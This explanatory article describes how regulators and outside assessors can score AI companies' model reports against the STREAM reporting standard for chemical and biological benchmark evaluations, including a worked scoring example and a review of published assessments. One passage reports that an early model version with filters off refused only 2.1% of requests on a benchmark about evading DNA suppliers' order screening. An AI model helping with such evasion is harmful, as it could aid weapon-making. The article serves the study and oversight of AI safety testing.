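# How regulators and outside assessors can use reporting standards to check AI companies' model reports

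## What model reports are and what it means to check one

A model report is a document in which an AI company describes how it tested a new model for dangerous abilities and why it judged the model safe to release. Companies call these documents "system cards" or "model cards", and the terms are interchangeable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, uses the term "model card" in its second paragraph. For most people outside the company, the report is the only account of the tests they will get, so a regulator or researcher who wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon starts with the company's own account.

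Companies usually publish the report on the day they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September. A later model from the same family may get only a supplement. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in October. The text can also change after publication. The change log at the top of the Astra card has six entries for September alone, so anyone who checks a report has to note which version they read.

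### An example from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is fairly typical of current model reports. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the public product and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. The report is more than 200 pages long, and about sixteen of those pages cover chemical and biological tests. Other chapters cover hacking, the model's ability to speed up AI research, its honesty, and its possible welfare. About forty pages, the part a customer would read, cover ordinary skills such as coding and mathematics.

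Anthropic uses two levels to assess biological risk. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, acknowledged some uncertainty about this, and released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. An assessor can examine the test results, the judgment Anthropic based on them, and the release decision that followed.

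Three weeks later the company published another full report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the company's case is that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so anyone checking the second report also needs the first.

### The basic terms

A **dangerous capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Some are experiments with people, which measure whether novices do better at a task with the model than without it. Many are **benchmarks**, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different models can be tested in the same way. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

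The score depends heavily on **elicitation**, meaning the prompting, tools, sampling and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. For an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and ran its other safety tests at the lowest settings because most users get those. Safeguards can also lower the score. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test however much it knows, so companies often test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

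A **baseline** is a comparison score, usually from human experts, used to interpret the model's score. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% on the virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Without the baseline, a reader might think 61% was a middling score.

A **threshold**, such as CB-2, is a level of ability at which a company has said it will do something, like add safeguards or hold back a release. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

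A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what the thresholds are, and what it does when a model crosses one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company.

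Thresholds are written in words, so someone has to argue from numerical benchmark results to a conclusion about whether a model meets them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by the threshold they inform, with one set for "High" and another for "Critical". The outcome is a short list of ratings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. News coverage tends to report the ratings without the argument behind them.

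### How the model card became a safety document

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a machine-learning model, stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The main worry at the time was that a system might serve some groups worse than others. The format became widely used. Companies later promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, first in voluntary commitments to the White House and in their own safety frameworks, and then under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They added the results to the model cards they were already publishing.

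The reports grew, but their descriptions of method did not keep up. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complained that model reports "frequently omit basic methodological details". They pointed to private tests with little documentation, published benchmarks that companies had altered without explaining how, and claims of beating the average human that did not define "average human". They also had some sympathy for the reports' writers, who often work under commercial deadlines and cannot safely publish certain details of a weapons test.

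In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. None included a sample question from a chemical or biological benchmark, and none fully described how the company elicited the model's capabilities. Those reports are now more than a year old and newer ones may be better, but the three show that a long report from a leading company can lack information a reader needs to interpret a score.

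### Complete, supported, true

Suppose a company reports that its new model scored 62% on a biology test, and concludes that the model could not give meaningful help to somebody trying to make a pathogen. An assessor can ask whether the report is complete, whether its evidence supports the conclusion, and whether its statements are true. These questions should be kept separate because each calls for different evidence.

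To check whether the report is *complete*, the assessor needs its text and a list of what it should disclose, such as how many questions the test had, whether they were multiple choice, which version of the model was tested, whether safeguards were on, and how human experts scored. A reporting standard provides such a list. STREAM has 28 criteria, and an assessor can also use it as a scoring rubric. This check takes care and some judgment, but no access to the company. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions about risk. A report could therefore disclose every item on the list even if the company's 62% came from a poor test, such as a quiz on school biology.

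Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion requires someone who knows the subject, and often facts from outside the report. If experts average 22% on the test, a score of 62% counts against the company's conclusion. If experts average 90%, it gives the conclusion some support, provided the test measures skills that a weapon-maker would need. Or suppose the safeguards were on, the model refused 30 of 100 questions, and the company counted refusals as wrong answers. The model then got 62 of the 70 questions it attempted right, which is 89%, and the reassuring 62% score mostly reflected its refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

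Something close to this has happened. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test where the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version it recommends, where they must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have hit its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format and nobody disputes the 59%, but a reader who inferred that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would have been wrong.

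To check whether the report is *true*, an assessor needs things that the company holds, such as the test logs, the model's actual answers, or the model itself to rerun the test. These can show whether the model really scored 62%, and whether that score came from one attempt or was the worst of ten. Close reading may reveal a contradiction, but it will not expose a wrong number that is consistent with the rest of the report. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of medical tests because the original runs had been misconfigured. In June, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after two days, because the first version said Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "max effort" when it had done best at "high effort". Neither error concerned weapons, and both companies published the corrections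 themselves, but an outsider with only the text probably could not have caught either one. Deliberate falsehood would be even harder to catch, and McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

So checking a report against a reporting standard directly establishes only whether the report is complete, though it also helps with the other two questions. Readers need to know what the test was to judge whether a result of 62% supports a conclusion. And a company that publishes the model version, number of runs and grading method has made claims that someone with access could later find to be false. But McCaslin and colleagues caution that even a very detailed report may not allow outsiders to repeat the tests, since these can involve private models or questions.

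Their standard goes beyond the published text in one case. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the company show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The reliability of this statement, called an attestation, depends on how well the party checked the detail.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which grew out of a request by the state's governor, also distinguishes disclosure from verification. Under the motto "trust but verify", it calls for companies to publish information according to clear standards, and for separate mechanisms through which outsiders can confirm safety claims.

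### Who does the checking, and what they can see

Academic and civil-society scorers work from the published report and other public information. Reed and colleagues did this, but they also sent their draft judgments to the companies and invited objections. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the reports into trading cards so that visitors can compare companies and look for gaps. Individual specialists read the reports too. Four days after GPT-6.2 came out, Turner (2026) was working through the report's sixteen pages on biology in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one test he highlighted, the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Readers can learn the test's size and purpose, but they can't examine the 21 results to judge whether they make a sensible test.

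A contracted evaluator, which works by arrangement with the company, can see much more than a reader of the system card and find problems that the reader couldn't. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested versions that are never released to the public, including one with no biological safeguards. On a benchmark about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, an early version with its external filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them under the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

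The access was limited, though. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio controlled its own methods. Running separate tests on a model also doesn't check the company's tests. SecureBio's 61% is good evidence about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in virology, but it neither confirms nor refutes a score that OpenAI obtained on another benchmark with other settings.

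Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models themselves and can also receive details that companies don't publish. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes. This puts the institutes in a good position to give attestations. How much an institute sees of a particular model depends on what the developer shares.

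A regulator starts with the same public text as everyone else, and the law determines how much more it can obtain. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance document for the regimes that apply to it, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice. If the invented company never disclosed its expert baseline, a scorer can mark the item as missing and write to ask for it, but a regulator with the right powers can require an answer.

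## The STREAM standard and how it is scored

STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025. They came from GovAI (an AI governance research organisation), METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), SecureBio, Stanford University and elsewhere. Companies can use the standard as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can score the finished report against the same list.

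### How the authors made it

STREAM is based on a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, had written for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests. In 2024 Righetti had also written *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post criticising the tests OpenAI ran before releasing its o1-preview model. Three lead authors independently expanded the checklist to cover shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result.

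STREAM was drafted to meet four goals set in advance: companies could not satisfy it with empty text, it added little work for safety teams, it never required a company to publish anything dangerous or proprietary, and it left scorers little room to disagree. To prevent empty compliance, it replaces vague questions, such as how the company developed a test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. Specific questions could require a lot of writing, but many of the sample answers drafted for STREAM took only a few sentences. STREAM also includes a three-page template that companies can fill in.

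They made less progress on disagreement between scorers. They clarified the wording in response to a trial in which five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports. But a few months later Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped to write STREAM, still found that applying it "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". A regulator's staff will therefore disagree about some grades.

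### What the 28 criteria cover

STREAM's 28 criteria fall into six categories. They are numbered by category, so 3.iii is the third criterion in the third category. Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part.

**Threat relevance** (three criteria) connects the test to a danger. An assessor checks that the report names the kind of attacker, the type of weapon, and the ability that would help (1.i). If the company leaves out the attacker, readers can't tell whether a test of graduate-level virology is about novices or trained scientists, and a score that is alarming if the attackers are novices may mean little if they are scientists who already have the skill. The company must also explain how much a high or low score would prove (1.ii). On an easy test, a low score is good evidence that the model lacks an ability, but a high score proves little. In one of STREAM's sample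 answers, a company treats any score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, and a higher score as only minor evidence that it can. The last criterion (1.iii) is a sample question with an answer, which is often the quickest way for a specialist to see how hard a test is, though the company may black out the dangerous parts.

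**Test construction, grading and scoring** is the largest category, with nine criteria, some of which apply only to certain tests. For every test, an assessor looks for the number of questions (2.i), the answer format (2.ii), and who wrote the answer key and how they checked it (2.iii). A small test gives a noisy score. Multiple-choice questions let a model guess or pick up clues from the options, and errors in the answer key can cap the score regardless of the model's ability.

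Open-ended answers need a grader, so STREAM adds three criteria for each type of grader. If people did the grading, the company must describe who they were, how they worked and how closely they agreed with one another (2.iv-a to c). If a language model did it, the company must identify the model, describe its instructions, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader (2.v-a to c). The way answers are graded can change a result. A grading scheme that is too rigid will mark down a correct answer for using the wrong units, and automated graders sometimes favour answers from models in their own family.

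**Model elicitation** (three criteria) covers what the company did to draw out the model's ability. The company must identify the versions it tested (3.i), because early versions are often weaker than the released model. It must also list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to bypass them (3.ii). An assessor shouldn't assume that the version without safeguards always shows the model's full ability. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages some skills.

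Criterion 3.iii, on elicitation methods, is among the most demanding. For the minimum, the company must describe how it prompted the model. It must state how it sampled answers (one attempt, say, or the best of five), whether the model had tools such as web search, and whether it had scaffolding, which is software that helps a model to work through a task in several steps. If the company fine-tuned the model for the tests, it must disclose that as well. For full credit, it must also:

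- explain how it designed the prompts, with examples where possible;
- list the tools and describe the scaffolding;
- give the limits on time or tokens, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary;
- describe the data or methods behind any fine-tuning.

The detail is justified because these techniques can have large effects on scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tom Davidson and others that techniques of this kind can each raise a model's benchmark score enough to rival that of a much larger model. Without these details, a reader can't rule out that a low score came from a company that barely tried to get a higher one, which would make it weak evidence of safety.

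For the three **model performance** criteria, an assessor looks for a suitable summary score (4.i), a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs (4.ii), and results under other conditions, such as with different tools or safeguards (4.iii). The average score shows how the model usually behaves, but for dangerous abilities the best run may matter more, since one good answer could be enough to help an attacker. In STREAM's sample answer, the average is 47.3% and the best run is 68.8%.

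The standard is slightly inconsistent about 4.iii. The detailed checklist at the end requires a company, for full credit, to confirm that it has published the highest score it got under any condition and to have checked the training data for the benchmark's questions. The main text includes neither requirement. An assessor should use the checklist, as Reed and colleagues did, and record that choice.

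**Baseline performance** has five criteria, which apply differently depending on whether the company compared the model with people. If it did, an assessor looks for the number of people, their qualifications and how the company recruited them (5.i-a), their scores (5.i-b), and the time, resources and incentives they had (5.i-c). Tired or poorly paid experts do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If there was no human comparison, the company must explain why (5.ii-a) and offer another reference point, such as an older model or the judgment of an expert panel (5.ii-b). Using an older model is convenient but risky, because if each model is only slightly better than the last, a series of reassuring comparisons can hide a high absolute level of capability.

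**Results interpretation** (five criteria) covers how the company gets from test scores to a decision. Because a company usually draws one conclusion from several tests, an assessor can grade this category once for the whole report. The company must state its conclusion and the evidence behind it (6.i), and what would have changed it (6.ii). It must predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months and, if it will publish the model's weights, over the next 12 to 24 months as well (6.iii). It must also report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release (6.iv) and whether there were notable doubts or disagreements (6.v).

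To meet the minimum for criterion 6.ii, on falsification, the company must state what combination of test results or other evidence could have changed its conclusion, and in particular what would have led to a higher risk rating. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered those conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. STREAM's sample answer lists five conditions, any three of which would have raised the rating. One is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks. A company that commits to such a list beforehand will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome score, although it may still change its mind if it admits doing so.

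The full-credit requirement in 6.ii is only that the report state *whether* the company registered the conditions. A company that says it didn't register them gets the same point as one that says it did. Several other criteria, including the one on whether anyone checked an automated grader's work, also give credit for disclosing the method even if the method was poor.

### The scoring rules

An assessor gives each applicable criterion one of three grades, separately for every benchmark in the report:

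- **Satisfied** (1 point): the report contains everything in the minimum and all or most of the full-credit details.
- **Partially satisfied** (0.5 points): the report contains everything in the minimum but too little of the rest.
- **Not satisfied** (0 points): anything in the minimum is missing.

The details required for full credit normally can't make up for a missing minimum requirement. For example, a company could describe its fine-tuning data at length and still get 0 for elicitation because it didn't say whether the model had tools.

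STREAM gives credit only for what the model report itself contains. Suppose a company uses a public benchmark whose creators published expert scores in their own paper. If the company doesn't repeat those scores in its model report, it gets no credit for them, even though anyone can look them up. STREAM sets this rule so that readers have all the evidence in one place and don't miss information split between documents. If assessors apply the rule strictly, it will lower the scores of the supplements that companies now publish for later models in a family, because these rely on an earlier report for much of their detail. An assessor who scores a supplement should decide at the outset whether to treat the two documents as one, and record the decision.

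As an exception, a company can withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, and the party provides a relevant attestation. Merely saying that it withheld something "for security reasons" earns no credit. The exception matters because other guidance encourages companies to keep some details from the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by an industry body of AI developers, places "in-depth evaluation methods" in a tier for sharing among trusted networks but not with the public. Fully specified threat models are in the same tier, though test results can move them to another. A company that follows this advice closely will need attestations to score well on elicitation, and possibly on threat relevance.

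Some STREAM requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and an outsider often can't tell whether those circumstances arose. For example, a company that alters a published benchmark has to disclose the change. If it doesn't, an assessor who doesn't know about the change will probably give it full marks. STREAM acknowledges this problem.

STREAM says that a report must be rated "satisfied" on every criterion to provide enough information for independent scrutiny. It puts the number at 28, but no single test can meet them all, because some criteria apply only to tests with a human baseline and others only to tests without one. The requirement is best read as every criterion that applies. Half points recognise an honest but incomplete effort, but they don't count towards a pass.

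### A worked example

Return to the invented company whose model scored 62% on a biology test. Suppose its report contains this summary, and nothing relevant appears elsewhere in the document:

> This test measures whether the model can troubleshoot virology experiments, which a novice would need to do to produce a known virus. Virologists at University X wrote the 120 multiple-choice questions, and we used all of them. We tested the version we are releasing, which has refusal training and a content filter, and a helpful-only version with neither. We gave each version a plain prompt with the question and the possible answers, and no tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The release version scored 41% and the helpful-only version 62% (95% confidence interval 53–71%). Twelve virologists with PhDs averaged 48%; the benchmark's paper describes how they took the test. For security reasons we have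 withheld a sample question and answer. The national AI institute has seen both and confirms that they are typical of the test. We conclude that the model could not give meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and we will release it with the safeguards above. Our safety team had nine days to consider the results, and no notable doubts or disagreements arose.

This is a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, so 20 criteria apply.

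| Criterion | What the assessor finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.i Threat and ability | Novice attacker, known virus, troubleshooting skill | 1 |
| 1.ii What a score would prove | Nothing | 0 |
| 1.iii Sample question | Withheld, with an attestation | 1 |
| 2.i Number of questions | 120, the full test | 1 |
| 2.ii Answer format | Multiple choice | 1 |
| 2.iii Answer key | Question writers' affiliation, but no quality checks | 0.5 |
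| 3.i Model versions | Release version and helpful-only version | 1 |
| 3.ii Safeguards | A list for each version, but nothing on refusals or attempts to get round the safeguards | 0.5 |
| 3.iii Elicitation | Prompt, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, but no sampling method | 0 |
| 4.i Summary score | 62% and 41% | 1 |
| 4.ii Uncertainty | Confidence interval, but no number of runs | 0.5 |
| 4.iii Other conditions | Scores with and without safeguards, but no contamination check | 0.5 |
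| 5.i-a People in the baseline | Twelve virologists with PhDs, but no recruitment method | 0.5 |
| 5.i-b Human scores | 48%, but no uncertainty | 0.5 |
| 5.i-c Human test conditions | Only a pointer to another paper | 0 |
| 6.i Conclusion | Conclusion and release decision, but no account of how the evidence led to them | 0.5 |
| 6.ii Falsification | Nothing | 0 |
| 6.iii Predictions | Nothing | 0 |
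| 6.iv Time to consider results | Nine days | 1 |
| 6.v Disagreements | None arose, but no procedure for handling them | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **11 of 20** |

The grade for elicitation is 0 because the company didn't disclose how it sampled the answers, so a reader can't tell whether the 62% came from one attempt per question or the best of several. The company supplied nearly everything in the minimum, and adding "one attempt per question" would raise the grade to 0.5.

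The company also gets no credit for the virologists' test conditions. An assessor might find in the benchmark's paper that the virologists had an hour each and no internet access, which would help in interpreting their 48% but would not change the grade.

The withheld question earns a full point because of the institute's statement. A strict assessor might object that the company could have printed a redacted version, which the criterion allows. An assessor who objects should say so in the comment beside the grade.

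The summary's biggest problem is that the company concluded the model could not give meaningful help, even though the model without its safeguards did better than the virologists on a skill the company itself considers important for making a virus. This problem hardly affects the score. If the virologists had averaged 90%, the conclusion would have been more plausible, but the total would still have been 11. In the rubric, 1.ii and 6.ii come closest to addressing the problem. To meet them, the company would have had to state what score would count as evidence of danger, which readers could then have compared with 62%.

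### Why totals can mislead

The number of applicable criteria depends on the design of the test. Seventeen apply to every test: three each for threat relevance, test construction, elicitation and performance, and five for interpretation. Another three apply if the test has a human baseline, or two if it doesn't. An open-ended test adds three more for its grader if either people or a model graded it, but not both.

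| | Multiple choice | Open-ended, with one kind of grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 20 | 23 |
| No human baseline | 19 | 22 |

So 11 points is 55% of the maximum for the invented test, but 50% for an open-ended test with a machine grader and no human baseline. Converting totals to percentages removes that distortion but leaves others. Suppose the invented company had never compared its model with virologists, but gave a well-supported reason and a carefully argued comparison with an older model. It would lose the one point it got for its human baseline and gain two for the explanation and the alternative. Its score would rise from 11 out of 20 to 12 out of 19, or 63%, even though readers would not have the comparison that cast the most doubt on its conclusion.

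All criteria also carry the same weight. Stating the number of questions takes a few words and earns as much credit as a full account of elicitation, so a company could raise its total by meeting the easy criteria while skipping the informative ones.

Adding up scores across tests also counts some judgments more than once. In a report with five multiple-choice tests, all with human baselines, an assessor makes 15 judgments for each test and five about interpretation for the report as a whole, which is 80 in total. Scoring each test out of 20 and adding the results gives a maximum of 100, because the five judgments about interpretation are counted in every test. A company that wrote one good page on its conclusions would raise its score on all five tests.

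McCaslin and colleagues present their sample results as a grid of grades, with space for a comment justifying each one. Reed and colleagues did the same for the real reports they scored, leaving a cell blank where a criterion did not apply. If every test has a zero for elicitation, a regulator can see this in the grid and ask the company for the missing information. An overall score such as 55% would not show the regulator what to request.

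### What the standard leaves out

STREAM covers one area of risk, chemical and biological weapons, and one kind of evidence, benchmarks. An assessor can't use it to grade a company's tests of hacking or of deception by the model. Even within biology, it leaves out red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, and human uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people. That is a serious omission, since STREAM itself describes uplift studies as increasingly important and often closer to real-world danger than benchmarks. It includes some preliminary advice on reporting these studies, based on interviews with people who had run them, but no graded criteria for them.

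The authors also warn against using the standard to judge directly whether a model is safe, because it grades only the reporting. They call version 1 a starting point that may contain errors, and they expect to revise it.

STREAM had no known revision as of December 2026. Reed and colleagues called version 1 the latest in October 2025, and GovAI's page for the standard still described only the chemical and biological version in January 2026. The closest thing to an extension is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper published in May by a different group. It has 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It is a separate framework, written partly because STREAM excludes such trials. An assessor who scores a report with STREAM today is therefore using the August 2025 criteria, and should state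 the version alongside the grades.

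## Running an assessment, and what published assessments found

As of December 2026, the only known assessment that uses STREAM's scoring rubric is an October 2025 paper by Reed and colleagues. Two people scored most of the tests separately, and then all three authors agreed on the grades. A regulator's staff could follow the same procedure with a few changes.

### From the report to a set of grades

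The assessor first has to settle which text to score. This means saving a copy of the report, noting the date and the latest change-log entry, and scoring only that copy. It also means deciding which companion documents count. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refers readers to an earlier document about Gemini 3 Pro for more detail on its evaluations. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies, counted the elicitation methods in the earlier document. A strict reading of STREAM would give no credit for them.

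The assessor next lists the evaluations. Reed and colleagues included every chemical or biological benchmark in each report and left out red teaming and human uplift studies, which STREAM doesn't cover. Deciding what counts as one test takes some judgment. They grouped several parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tests, into a single entry. An assessor who listed each part separately would get more grades and might judge the report differently.

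Two readers then score each test without seeing each other's grades. In the 2025 assessment, each reader split each criterion into its required elements, recorded the text, tables or figures relevant to each element, and judged whether the report met that element. After judging all the elements, the reader gave the criterion an overall grade and wrote a brief rationale. This is slow, but it lets someone else check a grade without rereading the whole report.

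Disagreements between assessors are hard to resolve without quoted evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary sheet from an earlier edition of its index, lists "AI (& human) baselines" for Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues, assessing the same model report, found that it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. The two groups may have had different tests in mind, and a quotation beside each entry would show whether they did.

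A grade of "not satisfied" usually has no passage to quote, so the reader should record which sections and appendices they searched. These grades also deserve a second search. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure indicators and compared some of their own searches with an AI agent's. The human team's main error was missing information that companies had published.

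After the independent scoring, all three of STREAM's 2025 assessors met, reviewed every judgment and tried to reach consensus. They settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Because time was short, only one person scored the Gemini report before the meeting. The group discussed it in detail, but people who start from one colleague's grades will probably miss some errors that a second independent reader would have caught. An assessor who has to rely on a majority vote or a single initial scorer should mark the affected grades, since a company is most likely to contest those.

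The company then sees the draft. Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary with the reasons for every grade, and considered any objections before finalising. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the average rose by 9.71 points out of 100, partly because companies updated their disclosures in response. Under STREAM a company can't add to its report this way, though it can point to a passage that the readers overlooked. Company comments mostly correct scores that were too low, because a company has little reason to report a point it didn't deserve. The assessor therefore has to recheck the full marks without the company's help.

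Finally, the assessor publishes the grades and the reasons for them, along with the version scored, the companion documents that counted, and any objections from the company that the assessor rejected.

### What the 2025 assessment found

Reed and colleagues scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. STREAM came out that August, so none of the companies could have used it as a checklist. The results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting, because the selection left out companies that had published no report or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to score.

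The paper counts 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because it merges the alternative criteria for human and machine graders, and those for tests with and without a human baseline. For 16 of the 23, at least one test in the reports earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those 16, at least one test earned full credit. No test earned any credit for the remaining seven criteria.

Individual tests did much worse than this composite. These are the scores that Reed and colleagues give in their summary:

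| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and a weapons-knowledge proxy test (its joint highest count) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The counts treat partial credit as a pass, which makes them more generous than STREAM's points. o3's ProtocolQA test at least partly met eleven criteria, so it earned between 5.5 and 11 points, or 28% to 55% of the maximum. Gemini's low counts also come from the report that had only one first reader.

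A long report can still score poorly. In its 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's coverage of biology and chemistry as having a "high level of detail", and noted that it covered more than ten evaluations over sixteen pages. Yet no test in that report met half of the applicable STREAM criteria. Both assessments could be right, since the STREAM criteria require particular facts, not length.

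The seven criteria that nobody met include giving a sample question, describing elicitation, and stating the conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out sample questions and elicitation details to avoid helping attackers, or because the details are commercially valuable. They recommend that companies use the redactions and attestations that STREAM already allows.

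The falsification row was all zeros, but companies were closer to meeting the criterion than those scores imply. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. But the criterion requires an explanation of how results on several benchmarks would combine to change the overall conclusion, and Anthropic didn't give one. A regulator would need to read the written reasons as well as the grid to see how close Anthropic came.

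Some omissions looked easy to fix. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have filled its gap by following a competitor's example. Reed and colleagues also examined three cases in which a missing detail affected how readers would interpret a result.

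### Assessments of 2026 reports

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the assessment on newer models. Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 report.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June and so predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Seven outside experts graded companies in six areas. In risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+, Meta got D+ and xAI got D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

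An assessor can't convert these letter grades into STREAM grades, because the experts judged the quality of the testing and the independence of outside reviewers as well as disclosure. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential. A company that got a C+ therefore can't tell from the grade which missing detail lowered it, though the institute published the panel's main criticisms.

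The evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful for this purpose. They show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report gave the number of attempts for a test on designing protein binders, and that Meta's report on its Muse Spark model spent about nineteen pages on biology and chemistry. This is at least consistent with fuller reporting than in early 2025. But the sheets mainly summarise what each company disclosed, without a test-by-test check for missing details. It is still unclear whether any 2026 report would meet STREAM's elicitation criterion, and finding out would require scoring one.

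### Measuring agreement between readers

Two readers who agree on 80% of their grades will have agreed on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report AI test results, uses the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of grades on which the readers agreed. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

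Suppose two readers each grade 100 criteria and agree on 80. Each marks 20% of the criteria satisfied, 30% partially satisfied and 50% not satisfied. The probability that both pick "satisfied" for the same criterion by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For "partially satisfied" it is 0.09, and for "not satisfied" 0.25. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 0.38. Kappa, the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved, is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.68.

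The correction matters most for sparse reports, where nearly every grade is a zero. If both readers mark 90% of criteria not satisfied and split the rest evenly between the other two grades, they would agree 81.5% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 90% is higher than in the first example, but kappa is only 0.46.

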